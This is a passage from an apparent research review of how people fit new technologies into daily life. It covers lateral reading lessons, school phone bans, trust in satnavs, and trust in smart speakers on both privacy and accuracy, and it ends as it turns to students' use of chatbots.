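Where people went online at home affected what it interrupted. When the computer was in the study, a person had to leave the room and the company to use it, so going online was a separate activity with a beginning and an end. With a phone or tablet on the sofa, people could go online in the middle of something else. Parents of new babies did this most. They had little time and were often stuck at home, so they shopped online, read advice on websites and forums, and used their phones while looking after the child. This usually changed the mother's use more than the father's. Place and use affected each other, since heavier use had driven the computer out of the study to begin with.

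Peil and Röser conclude that the re-domestication happened because the couples wanted to be together, and that new devices only made it possible, since laptops had existed for years beforehand. That is probably right about the move to the living room, but less convincing about the move to everywhere, which happened just as smartphones and tablets were spreading. The study covered 25 couples and had no comparison group without the devices, so it cannot separate the two causes.

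The German study did not measure whether people checked what they read, but where they go online could easily affect how often they check. Someone who had to walk to a computer in another room to look something up presumably did so when the answer mattered. Someone with a phone in hand looks up an actor's age, a bus time and a child's rash in the same evening, and most of those questions are too minor to check against a second source. The rash does need checking, but by then the person is in the habit of accepting the first answer. When AI summaries appeared in search, people had long been used to looking things up without getting up.

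### Courses for people without a helper

Introductory courses try to give newcomers the help that others get from a relative. In a chapter of *Domestication of Media and Technology*, Deirdre Hynes and Els Rommes studied disadvantaged women in Europe who were taking such courses. Haddon uses their work to argue that domestication can begin outside the home. What happened in the classroom affected whether a participant made the internet part of her life or rejected it. A course could therefore encourage or discourage people at the stage of appropriation, which a public body can seldom reach.

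Hynes and Rommes explained the differences between participants using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of capital, which covers money, education and know-how, and useful contacts. Participants brought different amounts of each to the course, which affected how well they did there and, through that, whether they kept using the internet. For example, a woman with a computer at home can practise that evening, and one with a confident friend can ask for help when she gets stuck. A woman with neither may do just as well in class but forget much of it within a few weeks. Haddon reports elsewhere in the same review that some people who were interested in the internet never took it up, and others used it little, because they knew nobody who could help.

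In this light, Marie's success seems to owe less to the course. By her account, she learned a lot at the community centre, and the course clearly changed what she did. But she went home to a house full of people who could help her, and she could save enough for a computer. The course gave her a start that her family somehow had not, and after that the support came from her family.

Other studies of courses found that people lacked more than equipment and contacts. *Changing lives*, by Rommes, Faulkner and van Slooten, compared two women-only computing courses, one in the Netherlands and one in Scotland. What the courses achieved for women with low self-esteem depended mainly on building their confidence. Such courses were popular across Western Europe in the 1980s but had gone out of fashion by 2000.

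Advice to public bodies now reflects these findings. The University of Twente's *Digitally inclusive municipality of Tilburg* recommends free courses in which making mistakes is normal, along with loaned or subsidised devices, help by telephone and affordable help at home. It also recommends that each household have one device that works well, which would have helped many people on earlier courses. An internet course for parents in poverty in the Dutch city of Enschede, which ran from November 2024 to January 2025, took a similar approach. It dealt in turn with attitudes and motivation, access to equipment, skills, and everyday use (Boerkamp, van Deursen and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating a digital inclusion intervention for parents in poverty*).

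Courses did change behaviour, at least for participants who had something to build on. How many people they changed is unknown, because the studies were qualitative and had no comparable group who went without a course. Some participants might have got online anyway with a grandchild's help. A course can also teach someone to search, email and shop online without teaching them to judge what they find, so they may still assume that the top search result is the best one. Later courses for people at work, such as those that teach journalists to use AI, at least have participants who return to a workplace with the equipment they need.

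### A label on the search page

Search engines sell some of the places at the top of their results and label them as advertisements. Unlike a course, the label reaches everybody when they need it, and they don't have to enrol in anything. It also avoids the V-chip's problem, which was that people had to set it up. But it works only if people notice and understand it.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, tested whether children could recognise paid search results in its yearly surveys of their media use. Interviewers showed children who used search engines a picture of a page of Google results and asked why the links at the top were there. In 2015, 16% of those aged 8 to 11 and 31% of those aged 12 to 15 recognised them as paid advertisements. A year later the figures were 24% and 38%. By then Google was marking each advertisement with an orange box containing the word "Ad", but most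 children still did not understand the label. Adults did better, but many of them also missed the advertisements.

The increase between the two surveys is encouraging, but two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and they cannot show whether the label, school lessons or experience caused the rise. A worse problem in the 2015 survey was that 19% of 12 to 15-year-olds believed that information must be true if a search engine listed it. The word "Ad" corrects such a child's mistake about the paid results, but not the larger mistake of believing everything the search engine lists.

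Ofcom's question tested whether children recognised advertisements. A teenager looking for trainers may know that the first link is an advertisement and click on it because it sells trainers, and there is nothing wrong with that. Another may recognise the advertisement when an interviewer shows him a picture and asks about it, but never notice it at home. The surveys therefore show that the label informed a minority of children, but not that it changed what anyone clicked on or made anyone more careful about the results below it, which can also be wrong.

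### Leaving the page to check it

A third approach, which came from watching professionals, teaches people what to do when they land on an unfamiliar website. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew (2019), in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, gave the same online tasks to ten historians, ten professional fact checkers and 25 undergraduates at Stanford University. One task was to compare articles on the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional, with a sensible name and a logo.

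Most of the students judged the small group's site the more reliable, and the historians were divided. Every fact checker chose the academy. The students and many of the historians had stayed on each page and studied its layout, references and web address, all of which the site's owner controls. The fact checkers opened new tabs almost at once and searched for what other people said about each organisation. Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading. It was more accurate and also quicker, because the checkers spent very little time on a site before they knew who was behind it.

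The method can be taught. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested it in government classes in an urban American school district. After some training, teachers gave six 50-minute lessons. The 271 students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online material was credible than 228 students in regular classes. The classes were matched rather than randomly assigned, so some other difference could have contributed. But ordinary teachers taught the lessons in a compulsory course, which is how a school system would have to do it.

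Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) found similar results in *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction in a general education civics course*, a study of 230 students, 136 of whom had lateral reading lessons as part of the course. By the end, these students were more likely than the others to leave a page and look elsewhere, and more likely to judge the page correctly. This is a better measure than recognition because the researchers recorded what students did as well as what they knew.

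The trials provide less evidence on how long the effect lasts. They tested students who had recently had the lessons and who knew they were doing a task about credibility. The nearest evidence on duration comes from a lighter intervention, a list of written tips on spotting false news that Facebook had shown to users in 14 countries. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested it in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5% in an American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians who were online. Several weeks later the gain was still measurable in the United States but not in India, and a sample from rural northern India had shown no gain. The tips also made people somewhat more doubtful of true headlines, though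 less so than of false ones. Any general call for scepticism risks this kind of under-reliance. Lateral reading should risk it less, since looking at other sites can vindicate a source as well as discredit it.

Of the three interventions, lateral reading lessons have the best evidence of changing how people decide what to believe, but only in tests. Students who open a second tab to check a source in class may not do so at home. Two experiments suggest that skill is only part of what determines whether people check. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) describes how 5,387 people saw a simulated social media feed and judged whether posts about science were valid. Some saw a pop-up recommending lateral reading, some were paid for correct answers, and some got both. The pop-up and the payment each made people check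 more. The pop-up improved accuracy only when the source was unfamiliar, while payment improved it overall. Payment doesn't teach people how to check a source, so many participants must already have known how but not thought it worth the effort.

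## The smartphone: constant use, manners and school bans

The German couples who began using the internet on the sofa did so largely with phones and tablets, and by then other people expected them to carry a phone. A television had mattered mainly to the household that owned it, but a mobile phone also matters to anyone who wants to reach its owner. The sociologist Rich Ling based his account of how the phone became ordinary on this difference.

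Ling (2012), in *Taken for grantedness*, compares the phone with earlier technologies, such as the mechanical clock and the car, that changed how people deal with one another and became so ordinary that hardly anyone thought about them. The first owners bought a phone for their own reasons, perhaps for work or in case the car broke down, and often had to justify it to sceptical friends. As more people bought one, they stopped fixing a time and a street corner to meet and agreed to ring when they got into town. Public telephone boxes began to disappear. By then a person without a phone was a nuisance to others. Friends had to make separate arrangements for them, and a football coach could not tell a parent without a phone that the match was off. This inconvenience gave friends a reason to press the person to buy one.

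Ling asks why people feel insulted when friends or relatives don't answer their mobiles. The reaction makes sense only if they assume that the other person has the phone within reach and owes them an answer. The older people Haddon studied in 1990s Britain could decide that a device was not for them without inconveniencing many others, which is harder to do with a mobile phone. But Ling's argument is about being able to reach people, and someone can take that for granted while doubting most of what appears on the screen.

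### Manners before rules

Phones also annoyed people by ringing. Ling's 1997 paper on Norway, *One Can Talk about Common Manners!*, already discussed phones in places where other people thought they didn't belong, such as restaurants. Most remedies were informal. Owners learned from one another to silence their phones, take calls outside and apologise for glancing at a message. Formal rules, where they followed, often began as complaints. Amtrak, the American passenger railway, set up its first quiet carriage around 2000 because regular commuters on an early train to Washington had asked for one.

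By 2015 Americans largely agreed about where it was acceptable to use a phone, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views on Mobile Etiquette*. Three quarters thought it was fine on public transport and 38% in a restaurant, but only 12% at a family dinner and 5% in a meeting. Yet 89% of phone owners had used theirs at their last social gathering. Some were probably taking photographs, which few people mind, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people broke a rule they agreed with.

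Complaints about phone use work best when the person who objects is present, and a driver alone in a car has no one there to object. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, has repeatedly found that nearly all drivers consider texting at the wheel dangerous, yet a sizeable minority do it anyway. It makes sense that legislators took up phones in cars long before phones at dinner, which families could manage themselves.

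### When the satnav is wrong

Drivers also use their phones for directions, and here people did form a norm of trust. That trust is usually sensible because the directions are usually right, but the interesting cases are those where they are wrong.

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes*, tested this with 53 students. Each student drove a simulated route three times while an experimenter gave directions aloud, then drove it again with a simulated GPS that pointed the wrong way at half the junctions. During that last drive, about half the students saw the correct turn after each choice, while the others continued down an identical-looking road.

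Students without feedback chose correctly at 87% of junctions when the GPS was right and at 52% when it was wrong, even though most had said they knew the route. They took longer to decide when the GPS was wrong (about 0.91 seconds against 0.76), so some of them probably noticed the conflict with their memory and followed the GPS anyway. Wrong directions reduced accuracy more on routes with ten junctions than on routes with six, as one would expect if people rely more on advice when they have more to remember.

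Students who received feedback were about as accurate when the GPS was wrong as when it was right, with no significant difference between the two. Judging by the published averages, they chose correctly about 70% of the time in either case, and so did no better overall than students without feedback, who gained as much from the good directions as they lost from the bad ones. Feedback stopped students from relying too much on the GPS, but they also lost the benefit of its correct advice, which was reasonable when the GPS was wrong half the time.

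A real satnav is right far more often than that. The same feedback would probably teach a driver to follow it, and the rare bad instruction would come after hundreds of good ones. Drivers also notice only some of the bad instructions. A driver who meets a locked gate knows that something is wrong, but one sent down a needlessly slow road never finds out. The experiment can't establish how real drivers behave, because the students saw drawings of roads from above, without landmarks, and risked nothing by turning left.

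Evidence from real roads comes mostly from accidents. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected 158 detailed news reports of serious incidents involving navigation technology. In more than 24% of them, missing information about the road, such as its surface or width, contributed to the incident. News reports can't show how often drivers follow bad directions, because a driver who sees a flooded track and turns round seldom makes the news. *The attribution of success when using navigation aids* suggests a further reason for caution. People tended to attribute a trip's success or failure to their own skill if they had used a map, and to the device if they had used a satnav. Since successful trips are seldom reported, news coverage focuses on the failures.

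People who distrust a machine's driving can still have trouble judging its route. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews in which drivers of partly automated cars described taking over on unfamiliar roads, where one kept the system on "a very short leash". Others took over because the car had chosen a silly route. A driver can see a car drifting towards the kerb on any road, but usually needs to know the area to spot a silly route. Some British councils deal with this by putting signs at the entrances to narrow lanes, telling lorry drivers to ignore their satnavs. These signs are more useful than a general warning about satnavs because they reach drivers at the place where the council knows the advice is bad.

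### Phones in pouches

*Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026) reports that as recently as 2018, American schools mostly let individual teachers decide how to handle phones. By late 2025, 35 states had laws or policies on phones in schools, 22 of them dating from that year. By May 2026, 41 states had laws. In a 2025 survey cited in *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?* (Figlio and Özek, 2026), one student in ten supported a ban at school, while 70% of principals thought bans improved the school climate.

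Figlio and Özek studied a Florida school district, one of the ten largest in the United States, that from 2023 required students to keep their phones silent and in their bags all day, including at lunch. The ban covered every school in the district, so they compared schools where phone use had been heavy with schools where it had been light. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) studied schools across the United States that had bought lockable pouches from the company Yondr, which students seal their phones in on arrival and carry until the end of the day. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) also studied pouches, but used the individual scores of 3.3 million students instead of school averages. *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans* (Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and da Costa) compared schools in Rio de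 Janeiro that became strict under a 2023 ban with schools that had already been strict.

| Study | Effect on phone use | Effect on test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Figlio and Özek, Florida | Phones detected per 100 high school students fell from 46 to 10 a day | Up 1.1 percentiles on spring tests |
| Allcott and colleagues, US pouches | Share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%, by teachers' reports | Close to zero |
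| Burland and colleagues, US pouches | Phones in use on school sites fell by about 20% | Up about 0.01 standard deviations a year |
| Lichand and colleagues, Rio | Fell substantially | Up 0.06 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A gain of 0.01 standard deviations would move a student in the middle of the range up by less than half a percentile. Burland and colleagues equate this gain to one to two weeks of extra teaching a year, or about half of what American students had been losing annually before the pandemic. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, gives the exact figure as 0.0087 and says that researchers usually regard even a gain ten times as large as quite small. Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist on the Burland study, told Barshay that the pouches were still good value, since they cost about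 $25 while tutoring costs thousands of dollars per student.

One pouch study found almost no gain and the other found none, but their results may differ more over several years. Burland and colleagues found that the gain seemed to continue after the first year. If it does, and if the yearly gains add up, a school would be nearly 0.03 standard deviations ahead after three years. Allcott and colleagues, averaging over the first three years, could rule out improvements of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. The studies used different tests, so both could be right about their own data, but the case that pouches help gradually depends on the gains adding up. Thomas Dee, who worked on the Allcott study, told the Associated Press that he hoped the Harvard team was right but that its estimates were "small, sensitive and based on just a few years of phone bans", according to ABC News' *Do school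 phone bans help students learn?* (2026).

One explanation for the small gains is that students have other screens. Figlio says they move to texting, games and social media on the laptops and tablets that schools still allow. The Hechinger Report describes a randomised trial in India, where about 17,000 students at ten colleges either stored their phones before class or kept them. Grades rose among those who stored their phones, especially the weaker students, and these classrooms had few laptops. A study in Sweden, where schools had adopted computers early, found no benefit from bans. Some students also get around the bans by locking an old phone, or a phone-shaped rock, in the pouch and keeping their real phone with them.

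The bans had drawbacks at first. In the Florida district, suspensions rose by 25% when enforcement began. In-school suspensions of Black students rose by about 30%, while those of white and Hispanic students did not change significantly. Suspension rates returned to their earlier level in the second year. In the pouch schools, suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year, and students' well-being fell before rising above its starting level.

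Students' phone use after school seems to have changed much less. Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025), in *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*, compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools, 20 of which barred recreational phone use. Pupils at the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less a day on their phones during school hours, but the study found no evidence that they spent less time on them overall or had better mental well-being. The study looked at the schools only once, so it can't rule out other differences between them, and 16 of the 20 strict schools let pupils keep phones in their bags. Still, the result fits the idea that pupils can follow a rule at school without carrying the habit home. Bans on AI are harder for schools in another way, because students do much of their work at home.

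### Laws on phones at the wheel

On 1 November 2001 New York became the first American state to ban drivers from holding a phone. For *Longer Term Effects of New York State's Law on Drivers' Handheld Cell Phone Use*, McCartt and Geary (2004) had observers watch drivers at junctions before and after the change. The share of drivers holding a phone to talk fell from 2.3% before the law to 1.1% shortly afterwards, but was back up to 2.1% a year later. In neighbouring Connecticut, which had no such law yet, the rate barely changed. McCartt and Geary thought much of the initial drop came from publicity, which had since faded.

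Phone use was growing everywhere, so this doesn't mean the law failed. A 2010 follow-up by McCartt and colleagues estimated that hand-held use was 24% lower in New York than it would have been without the law, and 65% lower in Connecticut, which passed its own ban in 2005.

Crashes are the more important measure. *Texting Bans and Fatal Accidents on Roadways* (Abouk and Adams, 2013) compared American states as they banned texting at the wheel. Fatal single-vehicle crashes in which the driver was alone fell moderately where the ban covered everyone and police could stop a driver solely for texting. Where police needed another reason to stop the car, the bans had no effect. Even the successful bans lost most of their effect within a few months, as if drivers had reacted to the announcement and then returned to their habits. Schools can enforce phone bans more easily because they can check every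 pouch every morning, while a driver can text for years without a police officer noticing.

### Limits people set for themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) asked in *Digital Addiction* whether people would use their phones less if they had a reason to cut down or a way to hold themselves to a limit. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

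For three weeks, one randomly chosen group was offered $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use of these apps. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with people who got no such offer. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song take this as evidence of habit, since the effect shrank but outlasted the payments.

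The researchers also gave some participants, chosen at random, a feature for setting daily time limits on their own apps, and did not pay them to use it. Over twelve weeks, these participants spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the apps, a drop of about 16%. People happy with their screen time would have had no reason to set limits that got in their way, so many participants evidently wanted to use their phones less than they did. The researchers estimate from their model that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

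These results are much better than the V-chip's, although both tools were optional. Parents used the V-chip to restrict a child, whereas these participants restricted themselves, with an app that researchers had already got them to install. They had also volunteered to let researchers record their phone use, and the experiment took place in the first months of the pandemic, when people were at home. It shows that limits help people who already have them available, but it is much weaker evidence of how many phone owners would seek them out.

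Some people restrict their use on their own, outside an experiment, like the WeChat users who returned to its social feed, Moments, with stricter limits. In a 2021 study that Peil and Röser discuss, Huang and Miao interviewed 21 people who had used Moments for at least six months and then stopped by choice. They found a loop of use, non-use and reuse, in which people domesticated the feed again by taking it up anew, giving it a new place, fitting it into the day differently and reconsidering how they appeared on it to others.

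This is re-domestication by choice, without a law or a new product to prompt it. The interviews can't show how common it is or whether the limits lasted, and the loop suggests that some people had to leave more than once. It also seems to have required a break, because it is hard for people to notice what they would and wouldn't miss about something while they are checking it every few minutes.

### Attention, courtesy and truth

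Phones are a poor guide to AI in one respect, because most phone norms are about attention and courtesy, such as listening at dinner, and few are about whether an answer is true. Someone who looks at a phone during a conversation offends a person who can see it and object, but copying a chatbot's wrong answer into an email offends nobody at the time, and the recipient may not notice the error. People therefore have much less opportunity to complain about misplaced trust in AI or to imitate others' good habits, which is mostly how phone manners formed.

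Self-imposed limits run into a similar problem. People can set a limit on their phone use and check whether they kept to it because the phone counts the minutes, but they can't do the same for the wrong answers they accept from AI, because they have no way to count them. Satnavs are closer to AI, since people trust them for their answers, but a driver finds out at the end of the trip whether the car is in the right town. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine or a tenancy agreement may never find out whether the answer was right.

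## Voice assistants: trusting a device that listens

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests, and a smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a built-in voice assistant. The first smart speakers went on sale in 2014, and Brause and Blank, in *Externalized Domestication*, put ownership at 24% of American households by 2018. Owners use them largely for music, as earlier families used the radio, but a smart speaker also sends sound out of the house. Its microphones stay on to detect a wake word such as "Alexa", and it then sends whatever follows to the company's servers, which process the request and return an answer. Sometimes it mistakes a television or a conversation for the wake word and sends sound that nobody meant to send.

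Owners have to trust a smart speaker in two ways. Accuracy trust means expecting it to do what they ask and answer correctly. Privacy trust means expecting that nobody will misuse what its microphones pick up. A person can have either without the other. Someone who finds Alexa hopeless at answering questions may not worry about the recordings. Another owner may rely on it every morning but unplug it before a family argument.

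Many buyers had met talking computers in films before they owned one. The media scholars Humphry and Chesher, cited in *Beyond the Hype* (2025), argue that HAL, Samantha and the ship's computer of science fiction had prepared households for voice assistants, and that manufacturers built on these associations when they chose voices and names. Silverstone and Haddon saw the same kind of pre-domestication in the wooden radio cabinet. *Beyond the Hype* adds that the abilities advertised between about 2014 and 2018 were modest, such as reporting the weather.

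### Errors people notice and recordings they don't

Most of what people ask a smart speaker to do is easy to check. Brause and Blank cite a 2018 study in which the median household gave 4.1 commands a day, with music making up 40% of requests and information 17%. If the speaker plays the wrong song or turns off the wrong light, everyone in the room knows at once. The students in the GPS experiment stopped following bad directions when they had feedback like this. Such feedback probably also keeps people's trust in the speaker to carry out everyday commands close to how reliable it is.

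Users get no such feedback on some requests. Peter, one of Brause and Blank's interviewees, wrote his own add-on for Alexa so that he could tell it when he had taken a pill and ask about it the next day. He asks because he has forgotten, so he can't tell whether the answer is right. He also put a speaker in the house of a friend of about 89 who kept falling, so that she could call out and have it phone him. Unless they test it, they won't know whether it can pick up a weak voice from the bathroom floor until she needs help.

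People get almost no feedback on whether they are right to trust a voice assistant with their privacy. If a company misuses a household's recordings, the speaker still plays music as before. In *Demystification of Technology*, Pins, Alizadeh and colleagues studied this problem over three years from February 2020 with 35 households, 16 of which had never had a voice assistant at home. They used a living lab, in which researchers study people in their own homes and build a tool with them. They wanted to know how people fitted the assistants into their days and coped with not knowing what the microphones recorded.

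Earlier studies that Pins and colleagues review found that some people kept their commands short, trivial or dull to give less away, while others were resigned to losing control of their data. Both groups kept using their speakers without deciding that the company deserved their trust, so daily use would be a misleading sign of trust in a survey. The researchers' main contact in each household was the person who administered the assistant and could see its records, although the microphones picked up everyone else too. Of these 35 contacts, 24 were men.

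### Where the speaker stands

People can't see what a smart speaker sends, but they can decide whether it is plugged in and where it stands. Domestication researchers call the choice of where to put it objectification. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia. They gave each user a kit with a diary and a map of the home, on which to mark the speaker and any place where they felt their privacy was at risk, and interviewed them afterwards.

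People who put the speaker in the living room mostly wanted it within reach. One man kept it by the television, where he spent most of his time. Their choice was a judgement about usefulness, and so about accuracy trust, since a speaker that seldom worked would not be worth keeping close by.

Some people put a speaker in the bedroom to control the lights or the air conditioning, but others wanted privacy there. A 19-year-old kept his in his room because his family didn't know he had one. A father put his in the bedroom so that visitors would find it hard to use. Another man said he had moved his out of the living room because he had a roommate. However, Alorini and colleagues' table has him living with his family and children, so the details of who lived with whom may not be reliable.

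All these people were protecting themselves from others in the house. Moving the speaker didn't limit what the company received, and a microphone in a bedroom may well pick up more intimate talk than one beside the television. Other participants thought a bedroom was the wrong place for a speaker for that reason. So the same position could mean that an owner was wary of relatives or unworried about Amazon, and the map alone can't show which.

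The father who kept his speaker away from visitors had put a second one in his children's rooms, "to lead them to the future", and they asked it questions for school. The Irish parents who bought computers for homework had a similar hope. A speaker in a child's room requires both kinds of trust, and the parent has to decide on both for the child. Another participant wondered whether children could have unlimited access and whether he could change that.

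Using a voice assistant probably requires the least trust in the kitchen. A cook can hear whether the timer rings, and the request reveals only that someone is boiling an egg, though the microphones stay on through dinner. Many owners have speakers in more than one room. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, included one participant who already had them in the living room, kitchen, bedroom and study, and in a daughter's house next door.

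Many of the Saudi users also muted their speakers or cut the power. "I didn't trust the mute button… I just unplug the speaker," one woman said. She has no way to tell whether the button works. She is right to distrust it if it doesn't, but if it does, unplugging is a small case of under-reliance, because she gains nothing from the extra trouble. About half the participants had looked through their recordings or changed their settings. The rest didn't know how or found it too difficult, and one complained of too many choices.

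Alorini and colleagues' method may have made people sound more suspicious than they usually were. With the kit, participants imagined a speaker that switched itself on and recorded a private conversation, or ordered groceries after overhearing a plan for a family gathering, and most people would say they distrust a speaker like that. The unplugging is better evidence, because several participants said they already did it.

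### Reaching into other homes

Peter's gift to his friend extended his own use of smart speakers to the friend's house. Nine of the twelve early users Brause and Blank interviewed in the summer of 2018 used their speakers in ways that linked several devices, rooms or people. Peter's wife could add to a shopping list by voice while he was on his way to the shop. Another man said "good night house" every evening to switch off the lights and amplifiers downstairs and turn on the bedroom lights.

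Brause and Blank use "externalization" to describe how networked devices affect one another's domestication, sometimes across households. Someone who wants to dictate reminders in the shower needs a speaker in the bathroom, and someone who says good night to the house has fitted a dozen other appliances into that routine. Seven of the twelve participants called themselves good with technology, so ordinary owners probably do less of this.

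It also means that one household can make another's decision about trust. Peter chose, bought and set up his friend's speaker, so she was relying on his judgement as well as on Amazon. That arrangement was kind, but after submitting their paper, Brause and Blank came across a news report of a husband who had used smart speakers and connected devices to spy on his wife remotely. In a few of the homes Rubens studied, men had used control of the wireless as a means of coercion, but they had to be in the house to do it.

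### How makers manage expectations

Companies work on both kinds of trust before a speaker goes on sale and for as long as it is in use. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on Amazon's Alexa, Google's Nest and Microsoft's Azure IoT, a platform for connected devices. The paper describes the companies' work as a cycle. Staff first shape what people expect through defaults, tone of voice and the wording of notices. They then adjust the product as they see how households use it, and try to repair the relationship when the product offends people.

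Company policy required one interviewee's team to announce recordings, and the team softened the announcement so that it would not interrupt conversation. "We follow GDPR but soften the tone; ethics should still feel polite," the interviewee said, referring to the European Union's data protection law. A blunt notice might put people off a harmless product, but the easier a notice is to ignore, the less it helps people decide what to say while the microphone is recording.

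The staff also looked for discomfort in how people behaved, and some treated a household's long silence as a sign of it. Amazon would presumably see the Saudi woman's unplugged speaker the same way and might respond by making the assistant less forward, which would not address her doubts about the mute button. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish fixing a fault from restoring respect through acknowledgement and apology, and expect companies to apply the lessons to later designs. But their evidence comes entirely from the makers, so it can't show whether households came to understand more accurately what happens to their recordings.

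### Letting people see the recordings

European law gives users some means of checking, because it entitles them to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Pins and colleagues found that people struggled to get the files, which could take several weeks to arrive from Amazon, and could hardly read them. So the researchers built CheckMyVA, a free browser extension that guides people through the request and displays their recordings and transcripts in charts.

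After viewing their data, some participants wanted to check their privacy settings, so the researchers added a link to them. This is modest evidence that people are more inclined to act on their own records than on a general warning. But the participants had volunteered for the project, and most of those who rated their interest in privacy rated it high or very high. Other owners would have to find the extension and install it, and the same difficulty made the V-chip fail.

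Even careful users can see only what the company chooses to show them. In May 2023 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon of breaking the federal law on children's online privacy by keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and failing to delete all the written transcripts of recordings that parents had asked it to delete. They also argued that the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts and stop improving its products with voice data that customers had asked it to delete.

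If the allegations were right, parents who requested deletion trusted a control that deleted only some of the data, and they could not have discovered this by using the device at home. Better instructions would not have helped. It took a government investigation to bring the alleged failure to light, and the settlement then applied to Amazon without requiring parents to do anything, much as the quiz law applied to broadcasters. The settlement gave parents better grounds for trusting Alexa with a child's voice, whether or not they had heard of the case.

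### When the maker changes a settled device

In March 2025 Amazon told some Echo owners that it was withdrawing the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting, which let certain speakers turn speech into text in the home and send Amazon only the text. Amazon said its new generative features needed the processing power of its servers. From 28 March it moved people who had chosen the setting to "Don't Save Recordings", under which Amazon receives the audio and deletes it after handling the request.

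A company can do this because much of a voice assistant is outside the speaker. Servers do most of the speech interpretation, and the owner's settings belong to an online account. The speaker also downloads new software automatically. In 2019 Google announced that an update would let its Nest Secure burglar alarm work as a voice assistant, and people who had installed it as an alarm discovered that it had always contained a microphone. Google said that leaving the microphone out of the specifications was an error.

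Owners who had relied on Amazon's old setting couldn't refuse the change and keep everything else as it was. They could accept the new setting and lose the feature that recognises each person's voice, mute or unplug the speaker between uses, move it to a room where people rarely say anything important, or replace it. The company, rather than the people at home, began this re-domestication. People seem to mind such changes more when they are attached to the product, as users of companion chatbots often are.

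Few households had to choose. Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of its customers used the setting, which it had offered only in English, in the United States, and on a few models. Parents rarely used the V-chip either, but the law required manufacturers to keep including it in new televisions. Amazon had no such obligation, and because so few people used the setting, it could withdraw it without upsetting many customers.

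### The generative replacements

Amazon withdrew the setting to make way for a larger shift from scripted commands towards open conversation. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google's Assistant, now Gemini, all moved in this direction in 2025, according to *Voice assistants find their next act as the preferred interface*, a review of the year by the market-research firm EMARKETER. The firm forecasts that by 2029 the share of internet users who regularly use smart speakers will fall to 30.7%, while the share using voice assistants on phones will rise to 48.7%.

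Older assistants mostly failed by misunderstanding a request or being unable to help, and people could hear when that happened. A generative assistant can answer almost any question fluently, even when the answer is wrong. A family that learned to trust Alexa with timers and songs may carry that trust over to questions about medicines, because the speaker has the same name and stands on the same shelf. Trust about privacy also changes, because people reveal far more in a conversation than in a request for a timer.

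Few studies yet show how owners have responded. Three of the 21 people interviewed for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) used Alexa+, the generative version of Alexa. Half of the 20 people interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) used Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant. Those interviewers asked separately about reliability, faith in the answers and privacy, so they could at least distinguish the two kinds of trust.

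The larger surveys concern chat assistants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and concluded that people come to trust an assistant more through use than through its reputation. Users of Anthropic's Claude, for example, rated it far more trustworthy than non-users did. But people who already trusted a product may also have been more likely to choose it, so use is probably only part of the explanation.

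Nearly all of Zou's respondents worried about privacy, but whether they acted to protect it depended on what they knew, not on how worried they were. That fits the Saudi users who had left their settings alone because they didn't know how to change them or found it too difficult. In a choice experiment, respondents were willing to pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep people from seeing their conversations, and they cared less about keeping those conversations from AI models. If smart speaker owners feel the same way, a company that replaces their assistant could help them most by telling them whether its staff can listen to the recordings and how to prevent it.

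## Students and chatbots: private habits and school rules

A chatbot is a program that replies to typed messages in fluent prose. Students usually use one alone, so nobody else sees the questions or answers, whereas anyone nearby can hear a smart speaker's mistakes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and students took it up faster than schools could agree on rules. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *From Tutor to Confidant* that teenagers' use of ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled between 2023 and 2024.

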